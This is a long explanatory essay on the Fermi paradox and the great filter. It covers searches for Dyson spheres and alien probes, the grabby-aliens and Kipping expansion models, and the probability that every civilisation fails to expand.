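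The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio made a related point in 2024, writing that posthuman evolution would not involve natural selection and so "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all" (quoted in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*). The usual objection, repeated in *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*, is that a machine which killed its makers would be unlikely to stop there. This objection doesn't apply to Popov's version, in which the makers are still alive and have taken good advice.

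Ivliev replies that a good adviser would still recommend backups. His reply applies once a civilisation has industry in space that can extend itself, which he calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry. This industry would need machines that can plan over long periods, build and repair things, use local materials, make at least some of their own critical parts, run computers for centuries and launch probes to other stars. He sees early signs of it in the data-centre satellite that SpaceX unveiled in June 2026, but nothing humans have put in space can yet repair or copy itself without supplies from Earth.

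For a civilisation past that point, sending backups is worthwhile if

pV > c

where p is the chance, over a billion years, of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value it puts on its own survival and knowledge, and c is the cost of the programme. Since small probes would cost such a civilisation almost nothing, Ivliev thinks that even a modest risk of disaster justifies them. He expects these probes to be light, to lie dormant for long periods and to copy themselves only within limits. If they are so cheap and useful, and none are here, then probably no old civilisation close enough to reach us ever got that far. He calls this the quiet expansion filter. It puts the filter before self-extending space industry, so it may be behind us or in the next century or two.

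The inequality leaves out the danger that worried Sagan and Newman. Suppose a backup would save a fraction q of what a disaster destroys, and that the probes themselves have a chance r of causing a disaster, perhaps by turning into rivals. The condition becomes

pqV > c + rV

When c is tiny, this is roughly the same as pq > r. If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent and backups would save half of what was lost, probes are worth sending only if they have less than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The resources needed to build them then hardly matter. An AI adviser could reasonably decide either way, depending on how far it trusted its own machines, so Popov's conclusion is more defensible than Ivliev allows. But different civilisations would probably decide differently, and Popov's explanation fails if even one sends probes.

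Ivliev's conclusion also depends on there being no quiet probes in the solar system. He acknowledges that they may be here but too small for us to have found, that they may be very sparse, or that some universal rule may forbid them. He prefers his own explanation because it doesn't require secrecy or universal agreement. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, draws the same conclusion from the missing backups but admits that such probes would be hard to find.

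### Searches for waste heat

A civilisation that uses a lot of energy is much easier to look for. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that a civilisation capturing a star's light must eventually release the same amount of energy as heat, or its structures would keep getting hotter. A swarm of collectors around a star, now called a Dyson sphere, would dim the star and glow in the infrared, so astronomers could see it even if its builders weren't trying to be noticed.

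The G-HAT survey used data from WISE, an infrared space telescope, to search for galaxies that turn a large share of their starlight into heat. Ivliev reports that it found no obvious case. This is good evidence against civilisations that fill a galaxy and use most of its light, and it supports the part of Hanson's argument that depends on seeing distant expansions. However, the survey could have missed a galaxy whose inhabitants used only a small fraction of the starlight.

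Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for partial Dyson spheres in our own galaxy. Its first survey covered more than a hundred million stars and counted those with more infrared light than expected. Dust and background objects can produce the same excess, so the count gives only an upper limit on how many stars have Dyson spheres. The tightest limit is about one star in 100,000, which would still allow a million Dyson spheres in a galaxy of a hundred billion stars.

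The second survey, *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024), looked for individual candidates among about five million stars within 300 parsecs, or roughly 1,000 light years. WISE had detected some 320,000 of them in both infrared bands where a Dyson sphere should stand out. The team compared these stars with 220,745 models of stars surrounded by collectors at 100 to 700 kelvin, and about 11,000 of the stars fitted a model well. A neural network removed stars in dusty nebulae, and further checks removed weak signals and blended images. Seven candidates remained, all M-dwarfs, which are small, dim stars.

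The search covered only structures that catch at least a tenth of their star's light. Around a star like the Sun, that is about two trillion times as much power as humans use, so a civilisation using a hundred billion times as much as we do would fall below the threshold.

Within weeks of the announcement, Ren, Garrett (who also proposed AI as the great filter) and Siemion (2024) offered a simpler explanation for three of the candidates, labelled A, B and G. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* reported radio sources close to each of them. WISE blurs together anything within about 6 to 12 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a distant galaxy almost behind a star can look like extra heat from the star. Galaxies with a bright, dust-covered black hole at the centre are especially misleading because they are faint in visible light but bright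 in the infrared.

*High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025) settled the case of G with sharper radio images, which show that the source is the active centre of a background galaxy, more than five arcseconds from the star. One estimate of how common dusty galaxies are suggests that chance alignments could explain all seven candidates.

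Meanwhile the project had found three more candidates, H, I and J. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked the nine that remained after G. They worked out where each star was when WISE photographed it in 2010 and tested whether the infrared light came from exactly that spot. They also searched deeper images for faint neighbours.

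| Candidate | Result of the follow-up |
|---|---|
| G | Background galaxy confirmed |
| B | Significant contamination, with a radio source in the background |
| C | Significant contamination, with another object 3.5 arcseconds away |
| A | Suggestive evidence, from a nearby radio source |
| H and J | Marginal evidence of contamination |
| D, E, F and I | No obvious sign of contamination |

The last four have not been confirmed as Dyson spheres. This method can't separate a star from a galaxy almost exactly behind it, and Ren and colleagues call for new observations of the candidates. Given how the others have turned out, these four seem most likely to be background galaxies too. A real Dyson sphere would be strong evidence for the views in this section. At a hundredth of the speed of light, its builders could get here in about 100,000 years, so they would have to be either very recent or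 content to stay near home.

### Searches for small artefacts

Quiet probes would leave no waste heat that these surveys could detect, so the place to look for them is the solar system, but hardly anyone has looked there. Ellery calls this "a much-neglected area" and notes that nearly all proposed targets in searches for alien technology are other stars and their planets. Haqq-Misra and Baum point out that a probe one to ten metres across could be in the asteroid belt or a stable orbit without anyone having noticed. On the Moon, a ten-metre probe would cover less than one part in 300 billion of the surface.

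The physicist Paul Davies and Robert Wagner have proposed looking for alien artefacts in photographs taken from lunar orbit, though these would not show anything buried. Ellery thinks the Moon would be the best base for a self-replicating probe, which might build a nuclear reactor there from local materials. The reactor would leave unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium in the soil long after the probe had gone. Mining on asteroids would be harder to recognise because its traces could look natural.

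Although nobody has settled the solar system on a large scale, something small could have come here without our knowing. Even a thorough search here that found nothing would not rule out quiet expansion elsewhere in the galaxy. In Ivliev's example, limited copying produces between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. If the copying stopped there, at most about one star in a hundred would have a probe, and ours probably would not. The search would be a much better test of expansions that try to reach every star.

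We would learn more from finding an alien probe than from finding nothing, because a probe would show that at least one civilisation had lasted long enough to reach another star.

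## The view that expanding civilisations exist but have not reached us

Civilisations may be spreading openly and already hold much of the universe, but not yet have reached our part of it. If they travel at nearly the speed of light, we would see almost nothing of them until shortly before they arrived.

### Why there would be little warning

A civilisation like ours can arise only where nobody has already put the planets to other uses, so it must arise outside the territory of every expanding civilisation. From there, it can see an expansion coming only after the light arrives and before the settlers do. If an expansion begins ten million light years away and moves at half the speed of light, its light arrives after ten million years and its settlers after twenty million, which leaves ten million years of warning. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the warning lasts only about 100,000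 years.

This changes what an empty sky tells us. Suppose that expansions begin at random and have by now taken half of all space. For any past moment, the region from which light could have reached us by today is (c/s)³ times as large as the region from which settlers could have, where c is the speed of light and s is the speed of expansion. By assumption, there is a chance of one half that no expansion began in time to reach us. The chance that none began in time for us to see it is then one half to the power (c/s)³. Dividing the second chance by the first gives the share of unreached places from which the sky looks empty:

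P = (1/2)^((c/s)³ − 1)

| Speed of expansion, as a share of light speed | Unreached places with an empty sky |
|---|---|
| 10% | practically none |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 75% | 39% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 99% | 98% |

These figures assume that an expansion looks unnatural from the start. If it does, our empty sky practically rules out a universe half full of slow expansions but is what we should expect in a universe half full of very fast ones.

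A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* pointed out that if civilisations were common and spread at nearly the speed of light, they would have filled the universe long ago, and most civilisations that ever saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier than we do. The speed of expansion therefore doesn't explain why any space is still unreached, so this view still needs a filter strong enough to have left room for us 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang.

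### Olson's bubbles

In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), the physicist S. Jay Olson made the first full calculation of how such expansions would fill the universe. He used the mathematics that cosmologists apply to phase transitions, in which bubbles of a new state appear at random, grow and merge until they fill all of space. In his model, each bubble is one civilisation's territory, and the rate at which bubbles appear depends on the number of Earthlike planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old.

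A wave of self-replicating probes leads each expansion. After a delay, the machines they leave behind rework the local matter so thoroughly that the waste heat is visible across the universe. Olson's scenario requires only a few civilisations to expand like this, and they need not do so deliberately. One of his examples is an accident in which a self-improving AI with a crude goal has no reason to stop at the edge of its galaxy.

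In his main example, the probes move at half the speed of light and the reworking takes 100 million years. A new expansion begins only about once every hundred billion years in a cube a billion light years on a side, but expanding civilisations have still taken 88 per cent of the universe by today. The reworked regions were already visible from 99.9 per cent of space more than a billion years ago, so someone living in one of the remaining gaps would have at least a 99 per cent chance of seeing them. We haven't seen any, so our universe evidently doesn't match this example, unless the changes are hard to recognise.

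Olson then raises the speed to 94 per cent of light speed, lengthens the delay to 800 million years and halves the number of new expansions. In this case the universe is 98.8 per cent full, but the reworked matter is visible from only 2.5 per cent of the unfilled part. The long delay helps to hide the expansion because nothing looks different until long after the first probes have passed. Space also stretches during the delay, so the visible edge can move outwards faster than light even though no probe does.

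Olson chose these numbers for illustration and did not claim they were likely. His follow-up, *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), concludes that aggressive expanders could be present but unobservable, or absent.

### Grabby aliens

Hanson returned to the great filter with three co-authors and a model that tries to estimate how common the expanders are. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, clearly changes the look of the space it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. All grabby civilisations expand at the same speed s. The chance that one has started in a given galaxy-sized region by time t, provided that no other has arrived first, is

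F(t) = (t/k)ⁿ

The model therefore has three unknown numbers, n, k and s, and Hanson and his co-authors estimate each of them from a different observation.

The power n is the number of hard steps in the history of life on Earth, because the chance of completing n such steps grows as the nth power of the time available. If the steps divide about 5.4 billion habitable years into roughly equal intervals, using the 1.1 billion years that remain for complex life as the interval gives about four steps, while using the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear gives about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six as a cautious middle value and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible.

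Hanson and his co-authors estimate the timescale k from today's date. They assume that our place and date are typical of those at which grabby civilisations start, so they treat 13.8 billion years as one random draw from the starting dates. Today's date can stand in for our own starting date because, if humans ever start a grabby civilisation, they will probably do so within ten million years, a negligible time on this scale. The draw counts even if our descendants never expand, just as someone who lands on a strange planet and judges that they could jump 1.3 metres has learned something about its gravity without jumping.

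The expansion speed s is estimated from the fact that we see no grabby civilisations in the sky. By the time a typical grabby civilisation starts, others already hold between a third and a half of the universe. If they expanded slowly, many of their territories would look larger than the full moon. Speeds below about a third of light speed therefore fit the empty sky very badly, and the estimated speed is more than half the speed of light.

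### Why our date matters

The reason to believe in grabby civilisations is that humans seem to have arrived too early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last two thousand times as long. If a civilisation takes six hard steps to evolve, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce one. Nearly all civilisations should then appear around small stars in the distant future.

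Hanson and his co-authors combined this power law with estimates of when stars form and how long they last. They found that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. With six hard steps, we would be among the earliest 11 per cent even if no planet stayed habitable for more than ten billion years.

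Grabby civilisations would explain why we appeared so early. If they are going to fill the universe soon, nobody will get the chance to evolve around a small star a trillion years from now, and our date is ordinary among civilisations that do evolve. This deadline applies to every kind of life, including life in the oceans of worlds quite unlike ours. Explaining our early date by the hazards of small stars instead requires assuming that hardly any kind of life could get round those hazards.

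Given all three numbers, grabby civilisations in the model hold an estimated 40 to 50 per cent of the universe today, and each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they could meet another civilisation in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

These estimates imply a much smaller filter than the one Hanson inferred in 1998. At the average density of stars in space, each territory would contain roughly 10¹⁵ to 4 × 10¹⁷ stars. One grabby civilisation per that many stars is roughly a thousand to a million times his earlier limit of about one per 10²¹ stars. The model allows for so many because most start late, and we see distant regions as they were billions of years ago, before most of the expansions there had begun.

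The model also limits how many civilisations have stayed quiet. Suppose only one civilisation in R ever becomes grabby. With a power of six, R must exceed 10,000 for us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy. If each civilisation lasts a million years, R must exceed ten million for us to expect that one is active there now. Anyone who gives humanity a better than 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming grabby should therefore expect that the Milky Way has never had another civilisation.

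The astrophysicists David Kipping and Avi Loeb took this to mean that humanity's own chance is about 1 in 10,000 or less. Hanson corrected them in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. The model makes no such forecast. If nobody else has ever lived in our galaxy, 10,000 is an upper limit on R, so our chances could be high.

### Kipping's model

Kipping argues that a model with many assumptions is easy to dismiss, because critics need to find fault with only one of them. His own model, published in June 2026, has a rate λ at which each galaxy produces an expansion, a speed u, and an earliest date at which one can start. It does not include hard steps or specify what an expansion looks like. He calls the expansions "infections", a term that covers self-replicating probes and anything else that spreads and leaves a region unable to produce observers like us.

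The share of galaxies infected by time t is

f = 1 − exp(−X)

where X is the average number of infections that would have hit a given galaxy by then, counting repeats. Because infections start at random and independently, the chance that a galaxy has escaped them all is exp(−X).

X is the sum of two parts. The first is the galaxy's chance of starting an infection itself, which is the rate multiplied by the time available:

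X_self = λ(t − t_start)

The second counts infections that arrive from elsewhere. An infection that started at an earlier time t′ has since covered a distance r(t′), so it could have come from any galaxy within that distance. The number of such galaxies is their density n_G multiplied by the volume of a sphere of radius r. Multiplying by λ and adding up all the possible starting times gives

X_wave = (4π/3) λ n_G ∫ r(t′)³ dt′

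Kipping measures r on a grid that stretches with the universe, because the expansion of space slows the spread of anything moving below the speed of light.

The universe is half full when X reaches about 0.69. Kipping calculates how rare infections can be and still get it there by today.

| Speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | One infection per this many galaxies | One per this many stars |
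|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 240,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| A tenth of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 million | 10¹⁷ |
| Near light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 billion | 10²⁰ |

The later starting date is cautious. The star Kepler-444 is about 11 billion years old and has five planets smaller than the Earth, so rocky planets existed by 2.8 billion years after the Big Bang. Adding the 4.5 billion years that the Earth took to produce us gives a date of 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. Kipping suspects that some rocky planets are older than Kepler-444's and that evolution was faster somewhere else than on Earth, so he prefers the earlier date.

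Nearly all the filling comes from X_wave. In the second row of the table, a galaxy has only about a one-in-a-million chance of starting an infection, but each infection has overrun half a million galaxies on average. The volume an infection reaches grows as the cube of its speed, so infections that travel ten times as fast can be a thousand times as rare and still fill the same volume.

The universe is also half full only briefly as it goes from nearly empty to nearly full. Since X is proportional to the rate λ, a tenfold increase in λ takes the universe from half full to 99.9 per cent full, while a tenfold decrease leaves it about 7 per cent full. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) says these results should make "any SETI optimist edgy".

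### What Kipping's thresholds rule out

Universe Today's *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life* explains the reasoning as a guess tested against experience. If infections start at the guessed rate, most of the universe should be infected by now, but we exist, so the guess seems to be wrong. That conclusion does not follow, because even if 99.9 per cent of the universe were infected, the remaining observers would all live in the other 0.1 per cent and could all reason the same way. Kipping recognises this, and whether the rarity of such gaps matters depends on disputed rules for reasoning from our own existence.

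The thresholds therefore show when the universe fills up. They limit our estimates of how often infections start only if we can assume that most of the universe is still empty. Even then, we cannot use them to distinguish an early filter from a late one.

The limit would be stricter if astronomers could recognise an infected region. In a universe half full of infections spreading at a tenth of light speed, an observer in an unreached galaxy could see about 700 of them. The average would fall below one only if infections started in no more than about one galaxy in 700 million, which is almost as rare as the threshold for infections spreading near light speed.

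Kipping was once sceptical of the idea that we live in a gap. In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024), he and the astrophysicist Geraint Lewis find it in tension with the cosmological principle, the assumption that our part of the universe is much like the rest. They add that astronomers could test it by searching very distant regions instead of our own neighbourhood.

*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) reviews possible searches, including those for civilisations that spread across many galaxies. Hanson and his co-authors suggest that if such civilisations change the appearance of their territory only slightly, we could look for its borders, which would appear as long circular arcs in the sky. Finding one would be strong evidence for these civilisations, but finding none would be only weak evidence against expansion near light speed, since few people in unreached galaxies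 would see any borders.

### Are we really early?

The grabby aliens model depends on hard steps much more than Kipping's does. If the steps of evolution were fairly likely once the planet was ready for them, as Mills and colleagues suggest, we have no reason to expect a steep power law, and the date when we appeared needs no special explanation. Kipping raised this objection in a 2024 video. He finds it simpler to suppose that small stars do not produce creatures like us and that aggressive expansion, for some reason, doesn't happen.

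Hanson replied that this would put a very large filter ahead of us, which he considers very bad news, but that is not evidence against Kipping's explanation. He argues more persuasively that Kipping has to explain why expansion almost never happens, when rough engineering calculations suggest that it is possible and competition would favour those who tried it.

Small stars are a problem for both sides. A deadline explains why we are not living a trillion years from now, but not why we orbit a star like the Sun when red dwarfs are already more common. *Solar Hegemony* (2025) compared several explanations for both when we live and what kind of star we orbit. A simplified version of the deadline did poorly because it could not explain why we orbit the Sun. The evidence favoured a limited window for life to develop over the deadline by about two to one, though that explanation was also weak.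 Hanson agrees that orbiting a star as large as the Sun is "modestly surprising". If most small stars are uninhabitable, that would explain why we orbit a larger one and remove much of the reason for proposing a deadline.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook rebuilt the model and questioned whether there could be both many hard steps and long-lived habitable planets. He considered two kinds of planet, one habitable for 5 billion years and the other for 100 billion. If there were many hard steps, nearly all civilisations would appear on the longer-lived planets, so our appearance after 4.5 billion years strongly favours a single hard step.

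In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that Cook's critique only restates the puzzle, since Cook's example has no deadline. With a deadline, long-lived planets would lose most of their advantage. He concedes that the date of our appearance could be explained equally well if there were few hard steps or if habitable planets were short-lived. That date is therefore good evidence for grabby civilisations only if we have independent reasons to reject both alternatives, and biologists and astronomers have not settled either question.

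A single date is also a small sample. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that life's success on Earth is no evidence of its chances elsewhere. Hanson replied in a letter to the journal *Inference* that the Earth's chances were probably close to those of other planets that succeed. This seems right, but it doesn't settle how many planets succeed. The model also depends on our date being typical of grabby civilisations, and one in ten of them must be among the earliest tenth. According to the paper, its power law may be a poor approximation if we are in that tenth, so the estimates for that case, which include the longest waits before a meeting, are the least reliable.

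Kipping also complains that a speed close to that of light is a "Get Out of Jail Free card", because no experiment could show that such aliens don't exist. Loeb objects that reaching this speed would take an unrealistic amount of energy. Hanson answers that he inferred the speed from the empty sky rather than assuming it, and that we will learn how fast ships can go long before we meet anyone. This makes part of the model testable. If engineers found that nothing could spread at more than a third of the speed of light, clearly visible grabby civilisations would be hard to reconcile with what we see. But Hanson's inference depends on grabby civilisations existing, and an empty sky is at least as likely if they don't.

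### Do the expanders count as observers?

The argument from our date treats us as a random draw from a group of observers. Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, asks why that group should leave out the grabby aliens. They would fill millions of galaxies for billions of years, so nearly all observers should be grabby aliens. If we should be surprised that we do not live around a red dwarf, we should be even more surprised that we are not grabby aliens.

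One answer is to count only civilisations that arose on their own planets. That is reasonable if the question is when civilisations begin, since a civilisation's descendants do not begin a new one. Barta objects that if we may leave out grabby aliens because we know we are not among them, we may also leave out the inhabitants of red dwarf systems for the same reason, and then the date when we appeared is no longer surprising.

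Another answer is that an expansion might contain hardly any observers. It could consist of unconscious machines, or of a physical disaster that spreads through space and destroys everything, including the civilisation that caused it. Barta finds it odd that civilisations so intent on expanding would leave their territory almost unpopulated. But a species replaced by machines would not have chosen that outcome, and nobody knows whether such machines would be conscious.

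Both models also assume that we can tell we are outside the regions these civilisations have reached. Kipping's requires only that infected regions stop producing observers like us, not that they become sterile. Hanson and his co-authors allow new civilisations to arise inside grabby territory, but assume that they would notice where they were. If civilisations instead expanded through the quiet probes that Ivliev expects, new species could keep evolving among the probes without noticing anything. There would then be no deadline, and we could not tell from our empty sky whether an expansion had already passed through.

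## Must the same filter stop every civilisation?

If most of the filter is ahead of us, something must stop practically every civilisation from spreading, such as a war, an engineered disease or a lasting decision to stay at home. The share that must fail depends on how many civilisations there were to stop, and on whether they failed for separate reasons or for the same one.

### How many may escape

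Suppose that n other civilisations reached our stage long enough ago for us to see what became of them. Each had a probability p of failing, which here means never starting an expansion that we could see, and what happened to one had no bearing on the others. The probability that all of them failed is then

P(silence) = pⁿ

If there are 1,000 civilisations, the filter must stop each one with a probability of about 0.9993 for there to be an even chance that none escapes. If there are a million, that probability must be about 0.9999993. Each civilisation's chance of escaping is then roughly 1 in 1,400 with 1,000 civilisations and 1 in 1.4 million with a million.

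A danger could destroy most civilisations and still be far too weak to explain the empty sky. Sandberg and colleagues note that if 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves, that would do little to resolve the paradox. At that rate, the chance that none escaped would be about 1 in 23,000 among 1,000 civilisations. Among a million, the chance would start with more than 4,000 zeros after the decimal point. A danger that kills nine in ten civilisations accounts for one of the filter's roughly twenty-one powers of ten. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Great Filter* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who could imagine global warming killing 100 million or even 900 million civilisations in every billion, but not 999,999,999.

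There may also be more attempts than planets, because a new technological species can evolve after the last one dies out. *Two Types of Future Filters*, a post on Hanson's blog, therefore treats a disaster that spares enough life as a delay, not a filter. If each planet gets ten attempts, a danger that stops 90 per cent of species will permanently stop only about 35 per cent of planets.

### Separate failures and common causes

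The formula treats all civilisations as equally at risk, but they surely are not. Oesterheld suggests in *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse* that if war is the main filter, more peaceful civilisations will tend to survive, and that civilisations that cooperate well will survive dangers that take large-scale cooperation to avoid.

Such differences make silence less likely. Take ten civilisations whose average chance of failing is 0.5. If all ten face exactly that risk, the chance that they all fail is about 0.001. If five of them have a 0.9 chance of failing and the other five a 0.1 chance, the average is the same, but the chance that all ten fail drops to about 1 in 170,000, because at least one of the safer five will almost certainly get through. (If each civilisation's risk is itself an independent random draw, only the average matters and the answer stays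 at 0.001.)

Our ignorance of p has the opposite effect. Suppose that p is the same for all ten civilisations and, as far as we know, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average is still 0.5, but the probability of silence is now 0.5 instead of 0.001. It would still be 0.5 with ten million civilisations, since either all of them would succeed or all of them would fail.

Silence is also much more likely under a milder kind of ignorance, in which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of silence is then 1/(n + 1) for n civilisations. For 1,000 civilisations that is about one in a thousand, compared with about 1 in 10³⁰¹ if we knew that p was 0.5. A common cause therefore makes the silence easier to explain, but it also makes earlier failures evidence that the next civilisation will fail. Anyone who learned that 1,000 civilisations had come before and all had failed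 should put the next one's chance of failing at about 99.9 per cent.

This affects which dangers are plausible candidates for a late filter. *The Great Filter isn’t magic either* gives an example in which we put the risk of nuclear war at 10 per cent, and then one of two studies appears. The first finds that earlier estimates missed important facts, and lowers the figure to 5 per cent. The second has excellent data and raises it to 20 per cent. The first study makes nuclear war a better candidate, even though it lowers the estimate. Both figures are far too low for a filter, but if earlier estimates missed important facts, the new one may be missing others, whereas the second study leaves little room for the true risk to be close to 100 per cent.

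A danger with an average risk of about 5 per cent could have a 1 per cent chance of killing every civilisation and a 99 per cent chance of killing 4 per cent of them. The probability that it kills all of 1,000 civilisations is then about 1 per cent. For a danger known for certain to kill 20 per cent of civilisations, the probability is about 1 in 10⁶⁹⁹, despite the higher average risk. The post concludes that anyone who fears a late filter should worry more about biotechnology, where estimates of the risk are poor, than about asteroids, where they are good.

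The same reasoning applies to civilisations that flourish without our noticing. Sandberg and colleagues distinguish individual failures of detection from systematic ones. If each of 1,000 civilisations separately has a 99 per cent chance of escaping our notice, we should still expect to notice about ten. But suppose there is a chance s that we can't detect any of them, for a reason that applies to them all. Then

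P(silence) = s + (1 − s) × P(silence if we can detect them)

and the probability of silence can never fall below s, however many civilisations there are.

### What silence does to the odds

The sky would be certain to be silent if a filter stopped every civilisation, or if there were no other civilisations to stop. A simple Bayesian calculation shows how these two explanations compare. It gives no weight to our own existence, which some disputed rules of reasoning would count as evidence.

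| Hypothesis | Probability beforehand | Chance of silence | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else arises | 50% | 1 | 98.9% |
| Ten others arise, and each separately has a 0.5 chance of failing | 49.5% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Ten others arise, and all must fail | 0.5% | 1 | 1.0% |

Each value in the last column is the initial probability times the chance of silence, divided by the sum of the three products, which is about 0.505.

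An empty sky practically eliminates the middle hypothesis. It doubles the probability of a universal filter and nearly doubles the probability that nobody else arises, so being alone is still a hundred times as likely as a universal filter, as it was before we looked. *The Great Filter isn’t magic either* makes the general point that an empty sky rules out the theory that there is no filter but doesn't change the relative chances of an early and a late one.

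Someone who was nearly certain that others had arisen would reach a different result. If they began with a 1 per cent chance that we are alone, 98 per cent that there were ten civilisations with separate risks and 1 per cent that there is a universal filter, they would end with about 48, 5 and 48 per cent respectively. The case for a universal late filter therefore depends on how plausible it was at the start relative to the chance that nobody else got this far.

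### The monocultural fallacy

Hart argued that any explanation based on alien behaviour would have to hold for every species throughout its history. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), the paper that set out the case for the G-HAT survey, Wright, Mullan and colleagues call this Hart's most underappreciated argument. They use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that something that could plausibly be true of one culture of one species is true of all cultures of all species. Their examples include having no wish to travel, wrecking the climate, fighting a nuclear war and losing oneself in computer simulations.

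The objection is a bigger problem for theories of restraint than for theories of extinction. A civilisation has to die out only once, and the chance that it will have done so grows with time. Restraint has to last for as long as the civilisation does. If a civilisation had a one in a thousand chance of deciding to spread in any given century, the chance that it still hadn't done so after a million years would be about 1 in 22,000.

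Haqq-Misra and Baum, who think that fast growth cannot last, reply that the Fermi paradox already assumes that other civilisations develop much as ours does. If humans could not sustain exponential expansion, then on that assumption neither could anyone else. This is a fair criticism of people who treat human history as a universal law. But the proposed solution requires much more similarity than the paradox does, because it works only if every one of a million civilisations stops expanding, while the paradox arises if just one continues.

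Sagan and Newman offer a better reply, which explains why different cultures would end up alike. They propose that a civilisation with nuclear weapons either destroys itself or loses its territorial and aggressive habits, so the survivors do not want galactic empires. Hanson objects that powerful groups both colonise and fight more, but that nobody has found a link between the two tendencies after accounting for power. He adds that even if a crisis did select against colonisers, the tendency to colonise would return wherever people remained free to differ.

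Permanent restraint would therefore need someone to prevent such differences, and *Two Types of Future Filters* describes a motive for doing so. A world government confined to one star might fear that colonists would escape its control and eventually outgrow it, so it might forbid expansion for as long as life survived. Any such government would have this incentive, whatever its culture. The post classes this as a disaster of too much coordination, and wars and similar disasters as too little. The two types together could stop more civilisations than either alone, since whatever protects a species from one exposes it to the other. But if half of all civilisations faced each problem and 99 per cent of each half succumbed, one in a hundred would still get through, so the two would account for only two powers of ten of the filter. The post also expresses doubt that a ban would last for the whole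 life of a civilisation able to reach other stars.

One civilisation might also impose its policy on all the others, as the oldest species does in one version of the zoo hypothesis. This avoids the monocultural fallacy, but the enforcer would still have to hide anything it built.

Some defenders of behavioural explanations say instead that only a few civilisations ever arose, so it is not so strange that they all stayed at home. Wright and colleagues answer that this amounts to Hart's conclusion that intelligent life is rare. With five civilisations in the galaxy, the probability p that each stays at home need only be about 0.87 for an even chance that all of them did. But whatever kept the number down to five among a hundred billion stars would then account for nearly all of the filter.

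### Causes that culture cannot change

An explanation based on a technology that kills its users whatever they believe avoids the fallacy, because the same devices are physically possible everywhere. This is why it is attractive to suppose, as Bostrom suggests, that a late filter would be a discovery practically every civilisation makes. But physics doesn't fix the order of discoveries. If one civilisation in a thousand established self-supporting colonies in other systems before discovering the fatal technology, about a thousand in a million would survive, which is enough to fill the sky.

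Laws of nature are the most dependable common cause. If travel between the stars were impossible even for machines, p would be 1 everywhere, and no civilisation would have to die out. Hanson also considers the possibility that creating small new universes with unlimited matter and energy is fairly easy, but sets off something like a supernova that stops ordinary colonists from leaving the area. He calls this perhaps the most optimistic of the explanations from physics, because civilisations could have all the resources they wanted in the new universes. He says that how much of the filter it could explain depends on how consistently the colonists are caught. Ships that left early enough would escape, so here too the timing would have to be nearly the same everywhere.

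Another proposed universal cause is the speed of light. Wright and colleagues describe the "light cage limit" that McInnes proposed in 2002, at which an exponentially growing civilisation collapses or agrees to stop growing because its frontier would have to move faster than light. The limit applies to every civilisation, but slower growth avoids both it and the collapse that Haqq-Misra and Baum expect.

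Natural disasters on many planets can share a cause. Gamma-ray bursts, flashes of intense radiation from dying massive stars, may once have sterilised large parts of the galaxy so often that no one could settle it. They should have become rarer as fewer massive stars formed. Wright and colleagues note that, on this theory, conditions might improve in all galaxies at about the same time, so civilisations everywhere would be starting late. The theory requires no assumption about how civilisations behave, but it is unclear how thoroughly a burst would sterilise a planet, since bacteria deep underground might survive. Sandberg and colleagues tested how correlations due to such bursts would affect their own results and found the effect modest.

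### Many partial filters

The sky could look empty even if no single obstacle stops every civilisation. With a 1 in 100 chance of passing each of Hanson's eleven steps, including the one still ahead of us, life has a 1 in 10²² chance of passing them all.

Among 10²¹ stars, the first ten steps would leave about ten civilisations at our stage. If each has a 99 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. With 1,000 civilisations, the same failure rate would almost certainly leave at least one survivor, so it would not explain the silence. A late filter therefore has to be closer to perfect when the early steps let more civilisations through.

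| Share of stars that produce something like us | Civilisations at our stage among 10²¹ stars | Share that may escape, for an even chance of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 1 in 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1 in 10¹² | 1 billion | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 10 | 1 in 15 |
| 1 in 10²¹ | 1 | 1 in 2 |

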